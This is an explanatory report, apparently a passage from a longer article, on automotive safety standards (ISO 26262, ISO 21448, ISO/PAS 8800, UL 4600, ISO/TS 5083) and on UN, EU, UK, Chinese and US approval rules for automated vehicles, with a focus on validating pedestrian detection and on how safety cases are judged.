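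Developers cannot directly measure the size of the unknown hazardous area, so they estimate how often its scenarios lead to hazardous events. They set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate derived from traffic statistics, and a validation target for showing that they have met it. For example, if the criterion is at most one hazardous event per million kilometres, the rule of three from the section on road mileage gives a target of about 3 million kilometres without such an event. A hundred cars averaging 30 km/h for ten hours a day would cover that distance in 100 days.

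But a hazardous event is counted only if someone notices it, and failing to detect a pedestrian often causes no crash. Progress can also reverse when developers retrain the detector or traffic changes.

### Hazards from components rated QM

The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a 2026 paper by engineers at Qualcomm, argues that developers wrongly treat a QM rating as proof that a perception component cannot create a hazard.

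One example is a driver assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Perception software checks whether the car is on a motorway. It misclassifies a similar road nearby as a motorway, so the car offers the function. The driver accepts, the system calculates a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

The engineers rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262, which means it needs no special safety measures. The injuries could be severe, but the situation is uncommon, a driver can normally control it, and the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is allowed. ISO 21448 requires further analysis of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however uncommon the situation, so this hazard still needs that analysis.

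The paper then derives example requirements for the software. It must classify correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it checks the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so the 99% requirement alone would allow 1,800 errors. The second requirement allows one error per 1,000 km at 100 km/h. The paper's example risk target is one undesired event per million kilometres, so to meet it, at most one error in 1,000 can lead to such an event.

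The paper reports no test results for this software, but one plausible scenario is enough to show its main point, that a QM rating does not rule out a hazard.

In a driverless car, the pedestrian detector is unlikely to be rated QM, because no driver can correct its mistakes. The parts around it are easier to overlook, and the paper lists image preprocessing among the components often rated QM. A filter that removes sensor noise, for example, might also blur a distant pedestrian who is only a few pixels wide.

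### Newer standards rely on a safety argument

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) acknowledges that it cannot give detailed requirements for making AI safe enough, because uses vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Developers instead build an assurance argument for each project. The document guides them through requirements, data, testing and operation, but they have to justify their own accuracy limits. Other standards still cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle.

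UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. Developers must present a safety case, and the new edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

ISO/TS 5083 grew out of an industry effort. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) collected safety methods from 11 companies, including BMW, Baidu and Intel, with the aim of showing a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated driving does less harm than the average human driver. ISO turned this work into a technical report in 2020, then replaced that report with ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). ISO/TS 5083 covers risk criteria, design, validation and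 monitoring on the road, and includes an annex that applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

All five standards are under revision or discussion:

- **ISO 26262:** The comment period for a working draft of the vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*.
- **ISO 21448:** Work on a draft of the second edition reached a new stage on 3 July 2026, as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* records.
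- **ISO/PAS 8800:** ISO plans to turn this specification into a full standard with several parts. On 7 October 2026 it registered ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Later parts will cover specific methods, such as machine learning, and examples. A separate report on automotive uses began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.
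- **UL 4600:** The committee scheduled a meeting for 23 April 2026 to discuss proposed changes, including an annex with an example safety case, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission.
- **ISO/TS 5083:** ISO registered a new edition on 1 December 2025, eight months after publishing the first. The scope in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* exempts systems already in operation or development when the document appears, which would include today's robotaxis.

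### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins wrote his traffic-sign example for the British standards body BSI to show how developers can apply ISO/PAS 8800. He starts with the vehicle. A safety analysis sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this with the number of signs they expect on the road, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance. The result is three requirements for the detector:

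- It must detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must not report a stop sign where there is none, with a limit of 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins does not publish the permitted number of misses, so readers cannot check how he arrived at 95%. Like the per-frame limits discussed earlier, the requirement does not specify whether the misses may all fall on the same few signs or must be spread out. The false-alarm limit is also ambiguous. If it means that 99% of frames without a sign must be free of false alarms, a camera running at 30 frames per second could produce 18 false alarms a minute, which later software would have to filter out.

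Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms, but misses the rest at every confidence threshold, has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the combined limit but fails the 95% requirement. However, Hawkins does tell developers to show that their chosen limit satisfies all three original requirements.

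The data have their own requirements. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's camera and show only signs found on UK roads. Each box must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. All types of sign must appear equally often, and the data must cover every viable combination of the listed conditions.

However, the images come from Germany, while the vehicle is for the UK. The developers removed German signs that do not apply in the UK, reduced the surplus of speed-limit signs and merged rare wildlife warnings into one class. The data still lacks British signs that do not appear on German roads. Some signs also look alike but mean different things. For example, a "50" is in kilometres per hour in Germany and miles per hour in the UK. But UK law fixes the list of signs, so a reviewer can compare that list with the 43 classes in the data and identify every missing sign.

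The developers trained many versions of a detector, starting from a network built for an autonomous truck. They set aside 20% of the images for internal tests and chose the version with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. People outside the development team then prepared a separate verification set with extra images of extreme conditions. One goal was to show that the detector was no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The DeepCert tests described earlier measured its tolerance for artificial haze but did not include human drivers.

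### The same steps for pedestrians

Several of these steps become harder when the detector has to find people.

| Step | Stop signs | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted misses | A map shows roughly how many signs the car will pass | Nobody can count the encounters in advance, and the danger of a miss depends on where the person goes |
| Detection in 95% of frames | A car at 50 km/h has about 173 frames over 80 metres | Someone who steps out at 25 metres may leave four frames, so a single miss is 25% |
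| Position | Within 1.2 metres | Within 0.5 metres in the crossing study, because 1.2 metres can separate the pavement from the car's path |
| False alarms | A map can show that no stop sign stands there | No map shows where people are |
| Relevant data | The law lists the signs | No document lists everyone who may use the street |
| Labels | Annotators know the shape of the hidden part | Annotators have to guess the position of hidden legs |
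| Balance | Equal numbers of each type of sign | Someone must first decide which groups of people to count |
| Conditions | Six features, such as rain and glare | Also clothing, posture, luggage and movement |

Some steps carry over almost unchanged. Developers can still match the camera, keep the verification team independent and add images of extreme weather.

German images would also be useful for detecting British pedestrians. Traffic drives on the left in the UK, so people stepping off the nearest kerb usually come from the left rather than the right. Engineers can correct for this by mirroring the images, which would not work for signs because it would reverse the writing. But they have no list for pedestrians, like the one for signs, to check what else is missing. They might notice that the data contain no school uniforms or mobility scooters, but a reviewer could not confirm that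 these were the only gaps.

### Narrowing the domain and widening it in steps

Developers who cannot complete these steps for every pedestrian can first restrict the conditions in which the vehicle operates. ISO 21448 includes restricting a function as a safety measure, and Hawkins suggests that a vehicle might operate only up to a certain level of fog. A robotaxi operator could begin in one district, by day and at 30 km/h, then add night driving and later higher speeds.

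The main objection is that these limits do not control who walks in the district, and daytime driving provides little evidence about the first night. Supporters can reply that small steps limit the harm while evidence accumulates. Suppose earlier tests cannot rule out a rate of one dangerous late detection per 10,000 encounters at night. At that rate, the expected number of such events would be 0.2 for ten cars with 2,000 encounters between them and 20 for a thousand cars with 200,000.

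But a small trial also provides little evidence. If those ten cars have no dangerous late detections, that result rules out only rates above about one in 670. The operator has to either stay at this step much longer or widen the domain on weak evidence.

The car must also recognise when it reaches the limit. An error in that check can create a hazard, as in the hands-off driving example. Limits on time and place are therefore safer than limits on fog, which is harder to measure from a moving car.

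### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Some risk will remain in any domain, so developers need a way to decide how much is acceptable. Koopman, who helped to create UL 4600, explains in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of losses, not zero. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists four principles that developers can use under ISO 21448:

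- **GAMAB**, from a French phrase, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.
- **Positive risk balance** requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks.
- **ALARP** requires developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- **MEM** compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

The overall balance can be good even when pedestrians are worse off. Suppose human drivers in a city would cause 80 deaths among car occupants and 20 among pedestrians, while automated cars would cause 40 and 30. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half, so pedestrians would bear extra risk for the sake of car occupants' safety.

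Developers can address this by setting a separate limit for pedestrians. ISO notes that a single acceptance criterion may need several validation targets. But each additional limit needs its own evidence, and the earlier mileage calculations show how hard that evidence is to collect for pedestrian deaths alone.

### Do safety cases invite one-sided argument?

Critics also object to the form of the argument. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe.

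The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was based on the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that serious dangers had been missed, including the one that caused the fire.

A safety case for pedestrian detection could mislead even if every reported number is correct, because the numbers might not support its conclusion. For example, a developer could test on ten data sets and report only the best eight, or choose a scoring rule that ignores people lying on the road.

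Defenders reply that this is a reason to improve the review rather than abandon safety cases. UL 4600 lists hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider and requires an independent assessment. Reviewers can also ask for every failed test and the reasons for excluding any data set. Outsiders can spot the mismatch between SMIRK's written five-frame limit and the one in its results only because its developers published their safety case.

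Replacing the safety case with a fixed test would not remove the problem, as the track tests with reflective clothing showed. But an independent assessor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to accept a weak argument. The example safety case proposed for UL 4600 could give assessors something to compare a developer's safety case with, although developers might copy its structure without doing the analysis behind it.

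### Monitoring and revising after release

Under the newer standards, developers must also keep the safety argument up to date. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a chapter on operation. ISO/PAS 8800 covers collecting data from the road, regularly reviewing the assurance argument, and retraining and reapproving AI components.

Suppose electric scooters become popular in a city after a robotaxi service opens there. The operator's recordings show that the software mistakes the riders for pedestrians. The developer adds a scooter class, retrains the network, repeats the tests and updates the safety case before installing the new version.

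The strongest objection is that people on the street never agreed to help find the remaining hazards. A defender can answer that no amount of testing reveals every hazard, and that new drivers also put others at risk while they learn. This answer works only if evidence shows before release that the risk is low. A developer therefore needs a safety argument before releasing a car, even if monitoring can correct that argument later.

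Monitoring can also miss the events that matter most, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no detection to log. Operators therefore need the random samples of recordings described earlier, in addition to reports of crashes and alarms.

After finding a weakness, the developer may need weeks to retrain and test the network, and must decide what the cars should do in the meantime. If the weakness appears only at dusk, the operator can keep the cars off the road then. If it affects people wearing reflective strips, who could appear on any street at any time, the operator may have to slow every car down or suspend the service.

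## How approval rules moved from motorways to city streets

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. Approval is simplest when the law can list the tests and define what counts as a pass. Regulators managed this fairly well for motorways, but they needed another method for cities.

| Rule | Where the vehicle may drive itself | Who chooses the situations to test | Main basis for approval |
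|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Motorways and similar roads | Mostly the regulation | Listed tests with pass criteria, plus an audit |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Predefined areas and routes, and parking areas | The regulation, the manufacturer and the authority | Tests and the manufacturer's safety documents |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Any operational design domain (ODD) that the manufacturer can justify | Mostly the manufacturer | An audit and a safety case, with tests to confirm them |

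### Motorways and a formula for passing

UN Regulation No. 157 took effect in January 2021. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods while a driver stays ready to take over. It was the "first regulatory step" for automated driving in traffic, according to its introduction as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria. The first version allowed these systems only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h on the same kind of road.

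On such roads, a few numbers describe the main dangers. For example, the system must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in ahead if the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second. This is the earlier stopping-distance formula divided by v, with braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the limit is 1.28 seconds, or a gap of about 14 metres. If a test driver cuts in 20 metres ahead at that closing speed and the cars collide, the system has failed. (The regulation adds conditions, such as how long the other car's sideways movement must be visible beforehand.)

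The regulation also has a pedestrian test, since people sometimes walk on motorways after a breakdown. The car must not hit a person who crosses in clear view at up to 5 km/h. This criterion does not cover two common events on city streets, a person running out from behind a van and a person waiting at the kerb who might step out.

### Predefined areas in the European Union

In 2022, the European Union created approval rules for driverless vehicles in cities. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods, but only within a predefined area or along a predefined route. It also covers automated parking. Manufacturers must supplement the tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The documents cover everyday situations, failures and "critical" scenarios, which include unexpected conditions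 with an exceptionally low probability. The regulation identifies missed detection as a hazard that can arise without a fault.

It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in a comparable service. As with the overall risk balance discussed earlier, a vehicle could arguably avoid unreasonable risk under this definition while making pedestrians less safe.

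The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft because the tests focused on other vehicles. ETSC considered the coverage of pedestrians and cyclists insufficient for rules that included urban areas.

The EU also capped registrations under its scheme for driverless vehicles at 1,500 per vehicle type per year. The cap limits the harm from an undetected weakness, but also how much driving is available as evidence of safety. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 40,000 miles in a year without killing a pedestrian, their 60 million miles would rule out only pedestrian death rates above 5 per 100 million miles, which is more than 20 times the US average for human drivers.

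In March 2026, the EU prepared to lift the cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) no longer limits this use to predefined parking facilities, but requires the car to stay within its ODD and keep to a maximum speed of 30 km/h. The car must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and check that the car stops.

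The regulation defines that object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. Even for parking, then, the law specifies the places to test more precisely than the people. If a manufacturer chose a standing child one metre tall, a pass would provide no evidence that the system can detect a toddler sitting on the floor. The approval authority could challenge that choice, because it can ask for additional scenarios and sets the pass criteria.

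### Two UN texts and their dates

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two texts with matching technical requirements for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Supporters of the GTR included China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to session reports in the vehicle regulation database GlobalAutoRegs (*ADS*, 2026).

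Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected this in about a month. The official notice for Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, which should be about 30 January 2027.

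GTR No. 26 has been in the UN's registry since 24 June, but each country still has to write it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), signatories are expected to start this process, and any that cannot incorporate the GTR must notify the forum in writing and explain why.

### What the UN rules require

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained the approach in March 2026. As GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass criteria. A manufacturer has four main duties:

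1. It runs a safety management system, a set of company processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life. Assessors audit these processes.
2. It tests the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and shows that each method is credible. Under a June amendment proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it must also document the scope and limits of its simulation tools.
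3. It submits a safety case arguing that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The authority can run tests of its own to confirm the claims.
4. After release, it monitors the vehicles and reports "critical and significant occurrences", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises the duty. Each vehicle also needs a recorder for safety-relevant data.

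The manufacturer defines the operational design domain (ODD). Within it, the vehicle must obey traffic rules, respond to relevant objects and avoid collisions. It must also handle the limits of the ODD safely, by stopping if necessary.

An annex lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals that the system may encounter. This gives manufacturers a starting point, but people who behave the same way, such as by crossing the road, can look different. A manufacturer would still have to propose its own limit on missed pedestrians and defend it in the safety case.

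The drafters also had trouble defining "other road user". In May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition. Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question.

For situations that no list contains, the manufacturer must describe how it chose scenarios to cover the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" that the vehicle will encounter, in the wording reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. This avoids the need for a complete list, but assessors have to judge what was foreseeable. Electric scooters are clearly foreseeable by now, but it is less obvious whether a manufacturer should have foreseen that another car would throw a pedestrian into its vehicle's path, as happened in San Francisco in 2023.

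An official guidance document dated 13 November 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. It covers topics from driving performance to the structure of the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the May draft gave explanations and examples but added no obligations.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulation No. 185 requires, as a general concept, that automated driving be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", a phrase quoted in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would set no preferred way to apply this concept and would let manufacturers choose their own, as long as they explain their choice.

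A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) names two approaches, one that compares the vehicle with a reference driver and one that checks whether it behaves as a careful driver would.

The two approaches can disagree. In the Santa Monica collision described earlier, Waymo's comparison with an attentive human driver favours its car if that driver starts at the same speed. An assessor checking behaviour would also consider whether a careful driver would have been travelling at 17 mph beside double-parked cars during the morning drop-off. A manufacturer allowed to choose its approach could pick the more favourable one, so the assessor has to examine the choice as well as the result.

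Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, considers comparison with human drivers a reasonable foundation but insufficient without objective criteria. In its December 2024 survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" of whether automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would set a useful minimum, although the track tests with reflective clothing suggest that results could depend heavily on the dummy's clothing.

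### Britain, China and the United States

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national step to type approval. The government must also authorise a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally, and must assess the performance of the whole fleet every year. The Act aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for their use to improve road safety overall.

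In June 2026, the Department for Transport proposed that automated vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which it considers a higher standard than that of an average driver. When an earlier government consulted on the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some respondents to a later call for evidence thought it too low for machines that do not get tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

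China has made its rules binding sooner than the UN process requires. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. The standard covers systems whether or not they need a person ready to take over. China's representative at the UN talks said the national rules are based on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

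The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. NHTSA mainly investigates defects once vehicles are on the road. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket on updating its voluntary guidance, with comments due by 31 July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on the safety case, validation and driverless deployment. NHTSA also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

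Manufacturers and operators must already report certain crashes to NHTSA. Consumer Reports wants those reports to include the miles driven and whether the vehicle had left its ODD. Five injured pedestrians in 1 million miles would be far more worrying than five in 50 million, but a list of crashes without mileage does not show the difference.

### Whether assessors can judge the argument

The argument for flexible rules is that a fixed list of tests becomes outdated and encourages manufacturers to design for those tests. AAMVA (2026), which represents US state vehicle administrators, supports performance requirements instead of prescribed designs. Carmakers and suppliers welcomed the UN rules because the safety case leaves room for new technology.

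End-to-end driving networks are an early test of that flexibility, because a fixed limit on missed pedestrians might not suit them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in November 2026, experts broadly agreed that Regulation No. 185 could apply to these networks without treating them as a special case. Japan wants further work on how investigators could find the cause of a crash.

This flexibility makes approval depend heavily on the assessor. A laboratory can measure whether a car touched a dummy, but judging a safety case requires someone who can notice gaps, such as test images that contain no wheelchair users. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) therefore asks whether competent, independent auditors have approved the safety case. Consumer Reports warns that without such a review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

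Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in Regulation No. 185 applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and the British representative answered that they applied only to those that grant it. People in one country may therefore depend on an assessor in another, and a manufacturer could look for the least demanding authority.

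Authorities are likely to assess systems differently at first. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment instructions, and instructions with no matching requirement, so two competent assessors could check different things in the same safety case.

Recognition of approvals also raises the question of how far evidence from one city applies to another. The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, argued that tests in Greenwich and Coventry should not justify approval for an untested route in Milton Keynes. It considered "go-anywhere" approvals impracticable for the foreseeable future. Regulation No. 185 does not force an authority to accept a claim of safety on untested routes, since the safety case covers a defined operational design domain.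 But the authority has to decide whether the evidence supports approval for every street in that domain.

### Access to the manufacturer's data

Even a skilled assessor can judge only the evidence the manufacturer provides. Regulators are considering whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car, which would avoid repeating the assessment for every model. The UK and its approval authority warn in a paper that separate approval could lead companies to withhold information and leave legal responsibility unclear.

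Regulators also have to decide how much data to record after a system is released and who may see it. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, welcomes the UN rules in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) but warns that storing non-essential data would needlessly increase costs. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, ETSC argues that Europe is "driving blind" because no central EU agency collects crash reports on assisted and automated driving. ETSC wants a European agency that can investigate independently.

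The suppliers have a point about volume, since nobody needs every frame from every empty road. Storing the random samples described earlier would cost much less than storing everything, and the samples would still include some of the pedestrians the software missed.

The European Commission has proposed monitoring near misses as well as crashes. In its analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Time to collision scored 0.832. These measures could provide warnings before anyone is hurt, but a car can calculate them only for road users it has detected.

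In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles by auditing how companies manage data, training and changes. The proposal would avoid separate AI tests and new approvals when a software update changes a model. Requiring a full approval for every update could delay safety fixes, but an audit of company processes might not reveal that a retrained detector had become worse at finding children.

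Regulators already plan to revise the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has suggested requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the drafting group's mandate lists at least two expected rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.
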